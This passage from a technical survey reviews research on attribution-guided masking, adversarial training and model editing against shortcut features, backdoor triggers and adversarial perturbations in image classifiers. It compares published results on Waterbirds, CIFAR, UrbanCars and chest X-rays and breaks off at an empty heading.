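A natural shortcut, such as the grass behind cows, gets into the training data without anyone intending harm, whereas an attacker plants a trigger on purpose. In the standard example from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), the attacker adds a small red square to a small share of the training images and labels them all "dog". The trained network classifies ordinary photographs correctly, but it labels a photograph of a horse "dog" when the attacker adds the square.

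An adversarial perturbation requires no change to the training data. The attacker takes one image and changes its pixels slightly, in the direction that raises the network's loss. People usually cannot see the difference. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps within the same limit. Adversarial training generates such images throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly.

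Shortcuts and triggers are hard to tell apart. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto ImageNet cats without changing any labels, and adding a hat to other images then pushed the predictions towards "cat". A tennis ball acts as a trigger in ImageNet without any tampering. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports trigger-like patches in networks trained on clean data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a kind of planted backdoor that differs from natural weaknesses because only someone with a secret key can use it.

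Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against triggers must assume something about the data or the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature, the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output most. MaskTune relies on a similar assumption when it hides the most salient region, and both methods can fail if the core feature is stronger.

Whether relying on few features makes an attack easier depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ (an $\ell_\infty$ limit), the score can move by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If instead the square root of the summed squared changes is at most $\epsilon$ (an $\ell_2$ limit), the score can move by up to $\epsilon$ times the square root of the summed squared weights.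 For a network with a weight of 10 on one pixel, both multipliers are 10. For a network with a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels, the $\ell_\infty$ multiplier is still 10 but the $\ell_2$ multiplier is 1. Spreading the evidence therefore doesn't help against an $\ell_\infty$ attack such as FGSM, but it does help against an $\ell_2$ attack, and just as much when the additional features are shortcuts.

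### Attribution-aware refinement

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, start with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and compute LIME scores $\beta_j$ for its input features. They call a feature spurious if it meets any of three conditions:

- **Irrelevant.** Its score $|\beta_j|$ exceeds a threshold, but a well-trained ResNet-50 does not treat it as important.
- **Sensitive.** The slope of the output with respect to the feature exceeds a threshold, again without support from the ResNet-50.
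- **Unstable.** Its LIME score varies strongly when the input changes slightly.

This method uses the ResNet-50 to check whether a salient feature is relevant to the task, which MaskTune, RelDrop and SS-CA do not do. The check could keep core features visible that the other methods would hide. But a ResNet-50 trained on similar photographs may have learned the same shortcuts. If both networks rely on grass, the method treats the grass as relevant and leaves it visible. The paper's formal rule also omits the comparison with the ResNet-50, so as written it would flag every feature with a high LIME score.

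The refinement then has three parts. The algorithm sets the flagged features $\mathcal{F}$ to zero in the training images, penalises the network's sensitivity to them, and adds adversarial training with FGSM. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{F}}\left\lVert\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right\rVert^2$$

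The penalty matters because a mask alone does not stop the network from responding to a feature when it reappears. After retraining, the algorithm computes new LIME scores and repeats the process.

An earlier version of this work, *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (Nayyem, Rakin and Wang, 2024), also describes adversarial examples that change only the flagged features. The 2026 paper calls its adversarial training "targeted", but its formula perturbs the whole image.

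Wang, Nayyem and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the change an attacker needs to make. To a first approximation, this is the gap between the scores of the correct class and a rival, divided by the size of the gradient of that gap. Their bound overstates the protection because it leaves the flagged features out of the gradient, as if the network no longer responded to them. The penalty only makes those slopes small, and many small slopes can add up. Suppose the gap is 3, the absolute slopes of the unflagged features sum to 2, and 1,000 flagged features have slopes of 0.001 each. Leaving out the flagged features gives a minimum change of 1.5 per pixel, but including them gives 1.0.

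### Accuracy with and without an attack

The table combines results from both papers, which report the same CIFAR-10 figures wherever they overlap. The accuracies without an attack are approximate and come from the 2024 paper, as does the CIFAR-10 result for PGD at 0.03.

| Test | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, refined | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 85% | 61% | 55% |
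| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 54.29% | 72.59% | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.03$ | 21.95% | 50.05% | 11.38% | 24.62% |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 44.06% | 71.41% | 23.06% | 41.96% |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.03$ | 2.81% | 39.15% | – | – |

The large gains under attack come with a large loss of 6 points on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. The 2026 paper calls the loss of clean accuracy minimal but gives no figures for it.

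Its evidence on out-of-distribution accuracy comes from CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The refined network averaged 87.15% under FGSM at 0.01, compared with 70.30% for the standard one. Because the images were both corrupted and attacked, these figures do not measure the effect of corruption alone. They are also surprisingly high, since the refined network scored only 72.59% under the same attack on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images. The same research group trained networks on corrupted images in a related experiment and may have done so here, which would mean the test was not out-of-distribution.

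Nayyem and colleagues report that, without an attack, the standard network reached up to about 75% accuracy on corrupted images and the refined one about 70%. On this evidence, the method did not improve accuracy on these images.

CIFAR-10-C would be a poor test for shortcuts in any case. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, point out that such corruptions distort core and spurious features alike and leave the correlation between shortcut and label intact. For example, blurring photos of cows on grass blurs both the cows and the grass, but the grass still appears with the cows.

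### What masking contributes alone

The 2026 paper's conclusion mentions ablation studies, which would remove one part of the method at a time, but the paper gives no results from them. It also does not compare the method with adversarial training alone, so the share of the gain that comes from masking is unknown.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment without adversarial training. In *Explainability-Driven Defense*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) retrained a small convolutional network on images masked with Grad-CAM. One mask darkened regions that mattered more to the small network than to a ResNet-50, a criterion similar to the test for irrelevant features. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.01$, this mask raised accuracy under FGSM from 28.26% to 30.37% but lowered it under PGD from 8.91% to 8.26%. The full LIME method gained 18 and 27 points against the same two attacks. The two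 experiments used different networks and attribution methods, but the contrast suggests that most of the full method's gain comes from adversarial training or the gradient penalty.

Another mask blurred the regions with low Grad-CAM scores. Wang, Uddin and colleagues report that it gave the largest improvement against PGD, but accuracy was only about chance level, so the results are not evidence that the network recognised the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the network scored 9.89% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, compared with zero for the baseline, and between 9.3% and 10.5% at every attack strength from 0.01 to 0.1. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, it scored about 1%.

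### Saliency-guided adversarial training for chest X-rays

An earlier method hides low-scoring features and relies on adversarial training to deal with shortcuts. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from unfamiliar sources. They distinguished shortcuts, such as tags at the edge of an X-ray, from irrelevant features, such as the spine, that affect the prediction through noisy gradients.

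For each image $X$, the algorithm ranks the pixels by gradient and replaces the lowest 10% with random values. It then applies FGSM to the result, which gives an image $X'$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(X), y) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(X')\big)$$

The second term measures how much the predictions for the two images differ, which trains the network to give the same answer when the low-scoring pixels are missing. Li and colleagues expected the FGSM noise to weaken shortcuts because it disturbs the most relevant features, and because the traces left by different scanners, like adversarial noise, are hard for people to see.

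The ranking does not quite match this explanation. Irrelevant pixels should have gradients near zero, but the algorithm sorts by signed value, so the lowest 10% are normally the pixels with the most negative gradients. Li and colleagues suggest that these pixels may belong to background objects that mislead the model, but they could also be genuine evidence against the predicted class.

The next table gives the area under the ROC curve. The internal images came from the same dataset as the training images, and the external ones from other sources.

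| Training | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial only | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial with low-scoring pixels hidden | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Adversarial training alone accounts for 0.06 of the 0.07 gain on external images. Masking added the other 0.01 and recovered 0.04 of the score lost on internal images. The external gain from masking is probably noise, since external scores were 0.78 with 5% of the pixels hidden and 0.79 with 15% hidden, both lower than with no mask.

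The external set was also easier. Li and colleagues note that its negative X-rays came from healthy people, whereas the internal negatives could show other lung diseases. The external positives came from publicly available figures and online sources, and the negatives from a single US hospital, so differences in image source could also have affected the scores. The comparison between training methods is still useful, but the higher accuracy on the external set does not show that the network avoided shortcuts.

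### Whether adversarial training removes shortcuts

Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training often makes networks rely more on backgrounds. They tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against $\ell_2$-bounded attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$-bounded ones. On ImageNet-9, they measured how much accuracy fell when they swapped a background from the right class for a random one. It fell more than in standard networks for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models. In relative terms, the most strongly trained $\ell_2$ ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard one. On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between images with usual and unusual backgrounds grew in all the $\ell_2$ models and six of the $\ell_\infty$ models.

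Their explanation follows from the earlier calculation. If a network uses the background as well as the object, an $\ell_2$ attacker must divide a limited budget between them. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change both by the full amount allowed, so using the background protects the network only if the background's features are larger in scale than the object's. A bright tag on an X-ray may be such a feature, since noise that obscures a faint shadow in the lung would leave the tag readable.

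A planted shortcut can raise accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted half of the CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and the others slightly green. Strengthening the link between tint and label made the network more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the same link. High accuracy under attack is therefore not evidence that a network has stopped using shortcuts.

Adversarial training can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed linear classifiers on synthetic data with one core and one spurious feature. Training with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature when that feature was moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation was very strong, it did so only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious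 one. Shortcuts are usually easier to separate than core features, so adversarial training seems least likely to help when a shortcut is very strongly correlated with the label, which is when a defence is most needed.

### Editing the trained network instead

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to choose which layer of a trained network to edit. The method needs a corrupted image $\tilde x$, such as one with a trigger, and a cleaned copy $x$. It estimates how much each layer contributes to the difference between the network's predictions on the two images, then selects the layer where an edit should reduce that difference most.

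The edit treats the layer's weights $W$ as a table that maps incoming features (keys) to outgoing ones (values). It changes the weights so that the key $k^*$ from the corrupted image produces the value from the clean one:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys the layer already handles, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ limits the edit's effect on other keys. The algorithm finds the vector $\Lambda$ by optimisation. In the simplest case, where a logo activates one input feature and ordinary images activate others, the edit changes only the weights attached to the logo's feature. The algorithm then selects a layer again, and stops when the two predictions are close enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

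Yang and colleagues planted a half-transparent logo as a trigger in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 0.1% of those in ImageNet. Attack success is the share of images containing the logo that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With backdoor | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
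| Fine-tuned, 20 cleaned images | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Last layer edited, 1 image | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Layer chosen by attribution, 1 image | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Layer chosen by attribution, 20 images | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

Editing removed most of the backdoor even without attribution. With one cleaned image, choosing the layer by attribution lowered attack success by a further 1.2 to 1.4 points, though on ImageNet it also reduced accuracy by 1.1 points. Fine-tuning retrained only the last convolutional layer, so full fine-tuning might have done better.

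The method also worked on image artefacts that came with correct labels. In a set of skin photographs, coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. The original network scored 87.5% on images with patches and 61.5% on images without them. Yang and colleagues took ten images, covered the patches with skin from elsewhere, and edited the network. It then scored 62.5% with patches and 61.0% without. The edit removed nearly all of the advantage from the patches, but it did not improve recognition of lesions without them, which training on masked images is also meant to do.

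Unlike MaskTune, editing also requires someone to notice the artefact and make a clean copy of the image. Yang and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, reasoning that such attacks often need full access to the model.

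## When the salient region is the object, or there are several shortcuts

Hiding the features a network relies on is useful if they are shortcuts, or at least if hiding them does no harm. Most of the methods so far are based on the assumption that one of these conditions holds. But an attribution map only ranks regions by their effect on the output, and a core feature can have as large an effect as a shortcut.

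Reversing the earlier two-feature example shows the danger. Suppose the core feature matches the label in 95% of both training and test cases, while the shortcut matches the label in 90% of training cases and 50% of test cases.

| The model relies on | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on the shifted test set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the core feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
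| the shortcut only | 90% | 50% | 0% |

Standard training now favours the core feature, so the map highlights that feature and the mask hides it, leaving only the shortcut in the masked images. If the network then relies entirely on the shortcut, accuracy on the shifted test set falls from 95% to 50%. In-distribution accuracy falls by 5 points, just as it did when the defence worked in the original example, so this figure alone does not distinguish success from failure.

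The damage is smaller if the network keeps its old response to the core feature. A network that weighted both features by their reliability in training would follow the core feature whenever they disagreed, and would still score 95%. One short round of fine-tuning, as in MaskTune, is therefore less risky here than long training on masked images. SS-CA's filter on the predicted class offers limited protection, because the remaining shortcut can be enough for an image to pass it.

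### Where the attribution falls

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues tested the assumption by averaging the type of attribution score MaskTune uses separately over the core and shortcut parts of each training image. The core part scored higher on Waterbirds, but the shortcut scored higher on Dominoes, where the photographs show cars or trucks and the digits are 0 or 1. Both patterns were strongest in images with a low loss.

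Their explanation is that standard training favours whichever part makes the label easier to predict across the whole dataset. The strength of the correlation cannot be the only cause, because the background matches the label in about 95% of Waterbirds training images, while the digit matches it in only 90% of Dominoes images. But a 0 is much easier to tell from a 1 than a car is from a truck, whereas land and water scenes vary widely. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks prefer features that are easy to extract.

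A network can have a higher average score on the bird and still use the background. With standard training, accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.6% on average but 70.8% on the worst group, so the background still caused many errors. Hiding the bird would push such a network to rely even more on the background shortcut.

### Decompose-and-Compose

Decompose-and-Compose, proposed by Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues, uses the map to divide an image into two parts and then tests which part to keep. It starts from a network trained in the standard way and retrains only the last layer.

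1. Select the training images with the lowest loss, since the map is more likely to separate the two parts cleanly there.
2. Hide the lowest-scoring 20% of an image's pixels, then 40%, 60% and 80%, and record the loss each time. Choose the point where the loss begins to climb steeply. The pixels still visible there form the salient part.
3. Treat the salient part as the core feature in one training run and as the shortcut in another. Keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation data.
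4. Combine the core part of one image with the remainder of an image from another class, and give the result the first image's label.

Let $m_i$ be 1 on the part of image $x_i$ chosen as the core and 0 elsewhere, and let $b$ be the mean colour of the batch. The combined image is

$$\hat x = m_i * x_i + (1-m_i)*(1-m_j)*x_j + (1-m_i)*m_j*b$$

For example, the method can cut a waterbird out of a lake scene and paste it into a forest scene after removing the landbird there. The mean colour fills any part of the landbird's outline that the waterbird does not cover. The resulting image keeps the label "waterbird" but belongs to a rare group, waterbirds on land. Masking the lake would only have removed a cue, whereas the forest is a cue for the wrong class, which the network must learn to override. In the chosen settings, the loss weighted the combined images five to ten times as heavily as the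 original ones.

If the choice in step 3 is wrong, the label follows the background instead of the bird. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on validation data for both choices:

| Salient part treated as | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Dominoes | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| core feature | 88.4% | 79% | 19.6% | 84.6% |
| shortcut | 22.6% | 45% | 89.2% | 83.9% |

The salient part was the object on Waterbirds and MetaShift and the shortcut on Dominoes. On CelebA, the choice between the salient part and the rest made almost no difference, apparently because the map captured only part of the hair, which left some hair in both halves. The large differences on the other three datasets show that the map separated the core feature from the shortcut, but it could not be used to tell which was which.

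The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets. The last column is for a method that retrains the last layer on data balanced using group labels.

| Dataset | Standard training | MaskTune | Decompose-and-Compose | Retraining with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 86.4% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| MetaShift | 61.3% | 66.3% | 78.3% | 72.8% |
| Dominoes | 72.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
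| CelebA | 41.7% | 79.4% | 81.9% | 88.3% |

Decompose-and-Compose beat MaskTune on all four datasets, most widely on Dominoes, by 23 points. But it needs group labels for the validation images, both to decide which part is the core and to choose its other settings, while MaskTune uses no group labels. MaskTune's Waterbirds figure also comes from the corrected version of that dataset. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues did not try swapping random regions, so it is again unknown how much the map improves on random placement.

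### Identifying the shortcut without group labels

A network's mistakes can show which of its features are misleading. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) collects held-out images that a network assigns to the same class, some correctly and some wrongly. It then looks for directions in the network's internal features that would produce that prediction for all of them. If real waterbirds and misclassified landbirds share a feature that leads to "waterbird", that feature is probably not what defines a waterbird. The method retrains the last layer to classify the images correctly while making these shared features useless for prediction. This could go wrong when the animals in two classes look alike, because the shared feature may then be part of the animal.

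In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) found that ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 85.6% on Waterbirds and from 44.8% to 82.4% on CelebA. It did not help on either version of Spawrious, a dataset that pairs dog breeds with locations.

Alavi's method, PEEL, makes candidate edits to the training images, such as replacing the background, and measures how much each edit changes the network's output. One test used Waterbirds images with a watermark added as a second shortcut. The network was sensitive to replacing the background, removing the watermark, and replacing the bird with one of the other class. Like an attribution map, sensitivity alone could not distinguish the shortcuts from the core feature, the bird.

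PEEL therefore checks a sample of the edited images to see whether the original label still holds. This check rejected the bird replacements, and worst-group accuracy reached 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without the check and 66.5% for standard training. The damage was greater when the edits covered only the background and the watermark remained. Replacing the bird in 5% of the images then cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, which is worse than standard training. A mask should do less harm than these edits, because it removes evidence for the label without adding evidence for another class.

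### UrbanCars and ImageNet-W

A saliency map that always highlights a shortcut may still highlight only one of several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced two test sets for studying multiple shortcuts.

Each UrbanCars image shows a car in the centre, a background scene, and another object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other. An urban car may appear in an alley beside a fire hydrant, and a country car on a forest road beside a cow. Both shortcuts are misleading at once in only 0.25% of training images.

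ImageNet-W adds a transparent Chinese watermark to every ImageNet validation image. Li and colleagues made it after noticing that many training images of the class "carton" carry such watermarks, often the name of a carton factory. The watermark lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points.

None of the methods they tested uses an attribution map, but three resemble attribution-guided corruption:

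- **Cutout** hides a random rectangle, so it is close to a random-mask control. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* applied it with a probability of only 10%.
- **CutMix** replaces a random rectangle with a patch of another training image.
- **CF+F** uses the car's true location instead of a map. It makes one copy of the image with the car greyed out and another with noise in place of everything outside a box around the car.

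The table shows how far accuracy on UrbanCars falls below in-distribution accuracy when one or both shortcuts point to the wrong class. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, appears twice, each time with labels for only one shortcut. Last Layer Ensemble is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
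| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Cutout | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| CF+F | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reducing reliance on one shortcut often increases reliance on another. Group DRO clearly had this effect, more than doubling the loss from the unlabelled shortcut in both cases, and CutMix made the background problem about three times as bad. The evidence from Cutout and CF+F is much weaker, because their background figures differ from those for standard training by less than a point.

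When both shortcuts were misleading, CF+F also reduced the loss from 69.2 points to 19.4. It may have left the background shortcut in place because the box around the car still contains some background. A rectangular mask or a coarse attribution map could have the same problem.

Some of the side effects on ImageNet are very small. Training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but increased the effect of the watermark on cartons from 30 to 36 points. Each ImageNet class has 50 validation images, so this six-point increase corresponds to three images.

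The timing of the attribution map may also matter. Li and colleagues found that after one epoch on UrbanCars, the network's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. They also tested JTT, which gives extra weight to images that a briefly trained network gets wrong. JTT reduced reliance on the background when that network had trained for one epoch, and on the object when it had trained for two, but each time reliance on the other shortcut increased. A map computed once could similarly point to whichever shortcut was dominant at that point in training.

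Last Layer Ensemble avoids the trade-off by training a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combining their outputs. This requires knowing in advance what kinds of shortcut are present, a requirement that attribution-guided methods are supposed to remove. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that tests usually check only whether a model avoids known shortcuts, so they can miss a model that has switched to an unknown one.

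### Why removing one shortcut can lower accuracy

Alavi derives a rule for when this happens in a linear model whose features are independent given the label. A feature that matches the label with probability $p$ in training gets the weight $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. When the core feature is correct, the model's margin is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

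where the sums cover only the shortcuts that training has not removed. The model is right if $M$ is above zero. Removing a shortcut therefore hurts the images in which that shortcut was helping to outvote a misleading one.

For example, suppose the core feature matches the label in 85% of cases, and each of two shortcuts matches it in 90% of training cases and 50% of test cases. The weights are then 1.73 for the core feature and 2.20 for each shortcut. With all three features, the prediction follows whichever two agree. If one shortcut is removed, the prediction always follows the other, because it outweighs the core feature.

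| Removed in training | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on the shifted test set | Accuracy when both shortcuts mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 96.3% | 67.5% | 0% |
| one shortcut | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| both shortcuts | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Removing the first shortcut lowers the score on the shifted test set by 17.5 points, and removing the second raises it by 35. A researcher who stopped after one round would conclude that the defence had failed. One round can be too few in practice, as in MaskTune's test with two coloured patches, where the network still followed a shortcut afterwards.

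Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts during training never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. All groups are classified correctly once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, so removing every shortcut isn't always necessary.

Experiments with deep networks gave mostly the same result. On the Waterbirds images with watermarks, removing only the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where the watermark alone was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. In a set of cat and dog pictures with eight planted shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four were misleading. Alavi removed the shortcuts with exact edits, so these results show what to expect from a method that locates shortcuts perfectly, whereas a real attribution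 map would sometimes miss them.

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on ImageNet-9. Networks trained with informative backgrounds did worst on the shifted tests, those trained with informative watermarks did better, and those trained with both fell in between. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut, such as the watermark, may increase reliance on a stronger one. Their remedy includes blocking random attention positions, partly because nobody knows in advance which shortcut is stronger.

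### Whether using more features is enough

Defenders of masking can reply that it may help even if the network keeps its shortcuts. If masking makes a network use many features, it may fail less often than a network that uses few, even when some of the added features are shortcuts. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues expected MaskTune to have this effect.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) give the most developed version of this argument in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. They averaged the weights of a zero-shot CLIP model with those of its fine-tuned version. The averaged model correctly classified many images that both original models got wrong.

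Their example has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and its fur. The test image shows a dog with brown fur on grass. Grass suggests a cow and brown fur suggests a camel, so the models' scores for dog, cow and camel are (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6). Both models are wrong, but their average, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), is right because the shape supports dog in both models while the shortcuts support different wrong classes.

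In the theory that Lin and colleagues build on this, each shortcut fails independently with probability $p$, and when it fails it points to one of the three classes at random. With $p = 0.6$, a shortcut points to the right class 60% of the time and to each wrong class 20% of the time. A vote among three such shortcuts, with ties broken at random, is right about 70% of the time, even without a core feature.

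The argument requires that the shortcuts keep some of their predictive value on average, that they fail separately, and that no single one dominates the vote. The two-class example above meets only some of these conditions. Accuracy on the shifted test set was 67.5% with two shortcuts and 50% with one, because the two sometimes cancelled out. The core feature alone would have scored 85%. If both shortcuts always failed together, accuracy with two would also be 50%. Shortcuts could easily fail together in real data, since moving from a city to the countryside changes both the background and the nearby objects.

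Using more features also doesn't help in the worst case, where every shortcut is misleading. Worst-group accuracy includes this group, and each additional shortcut makes the group harder to classify unless the core feature gains weight too. The reply is therefore more convincing for average accuracy on datasets such as ImageNet-R, where cues may fail in many different ways, than for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or UrbanCars.

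Lin and colleagues studied averaged models, so their results do not show that masking produces a useful variety of features. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT, two methods that directly encourage variety. Both train several models that fit the training data but disagree on additional unlabelled images, in the hope that one will use the core feature.

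Success depended heavily on other choices. Accuracy dropped by up to 30 points when the unlabelled images did not have the mix of shortcut and label that suited the method. Using the second-best network and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement, even though Benoit and colleagues always picked the best of the resulting models. Masking faces a similar difficulty. It can push a network away from its first solution, but the features the network learns next depend on its architecture, its pretraining and what the mask leaves visible.

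## Whether better attribution maps mean better generalisation

For map-guided masking to improve generalisation, the map has to show what drives the network's predictions, and training on images altered according to the map has to change those predictions. SS-CA's small gain from replacing Grad-CAM with a more elaborate method depends on both conditions, so it does not show how accurate the map is or how much the training changes the predictions. Other studies test the two conditions separately. In some, people mark the right region by hand, which removes the problem of finding it.

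### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A map is plausible if it marks the regions a person would consider relevant, and faithful if it marks the regions that determine the network's output. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a plausible map marks the cow and a faithful one marks the grass.

A masking defence needs a faithful map, meaning one that shows which features the network relies on. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a map that is merely plausible would highlight the cow, and masking would then hide the cow and leave the grass. Relevance rank accuracy, which the RelDrop experiments used, measures only plausibility because it compares maps with object outlines. The deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it tracks how the output changes when regions of the input are removed.

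### Whether maps mark the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each shortcut indicated a single class. They compared two kinds of network by adding the shortcut to images from other classes. One kind switched to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and the other did so less than 10% of the time.

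The table shows the structural similarity between the maps for tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, and anything above 0.75 is high. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that passes back only positive signals.

| Images | Gradient, network uses the tag | Gradient, network ignores it | Guided backpropagation, network uses the tag | Guided backpropagation, network ignores it |
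|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network used it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better for the network that ignored the tag. This may be partly because the similarity measure also gives a higher score when two maps are blank in the same places. With the blurred background, none of the methods reliably showed that the network relied on the shortcut.

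Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with attribution maps, whether or not participants knew which shortcuts to look for. The median fell to 2 only when participants knew about the possible shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts instead of maps.

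A masking algorithm has an advantage over these participants because it hides whatever scores highest, without having to recognise the tag as a shortcut. The false alarms matter more for masking, however, because if the map marks a tag that the network ignores, the mask covers something harmless and may leave the real shortcut visible.

Later work is more favourable to attribution, though mostly when it pools many images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied how often a planted shortcut appeared, from 0% to 100% of images, and measured how much attribution went to real concepts. As networks came to rely on the shortcut, that attribution shrank, with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes. This measure tracks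 how strongly a network relies on a shortcut, but masking the shortcut also requires locating it in each image.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for where shortcuts lie in images by turning the attribution maps from a whole dataset into a ranking of image regions. The method can identify reliance on cues that people cannot see. The experiments covered faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, with the person's sex as the shortcut. Weakening the identified regions at test time raised worst-group accuracy. In these experiments, the researchers knew which shortcut they were looking for.

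Another way to pool maps is to sort them into clusters. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes a map for every image, links similar maps in a graph and looks for groups. If some digits are red and the network relies on the colour, their maps should form a separate cluster. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy on nine versions of five datasets. It worked well when the shortcut was background brightness, but failed on both versions of a hair-colour task with gender as the shortcut, and on two others. Even among the usable results, the labels for some rare groups were only 20% correct. Finding good clusters sometimes took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have found them.

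### Regions marked by people

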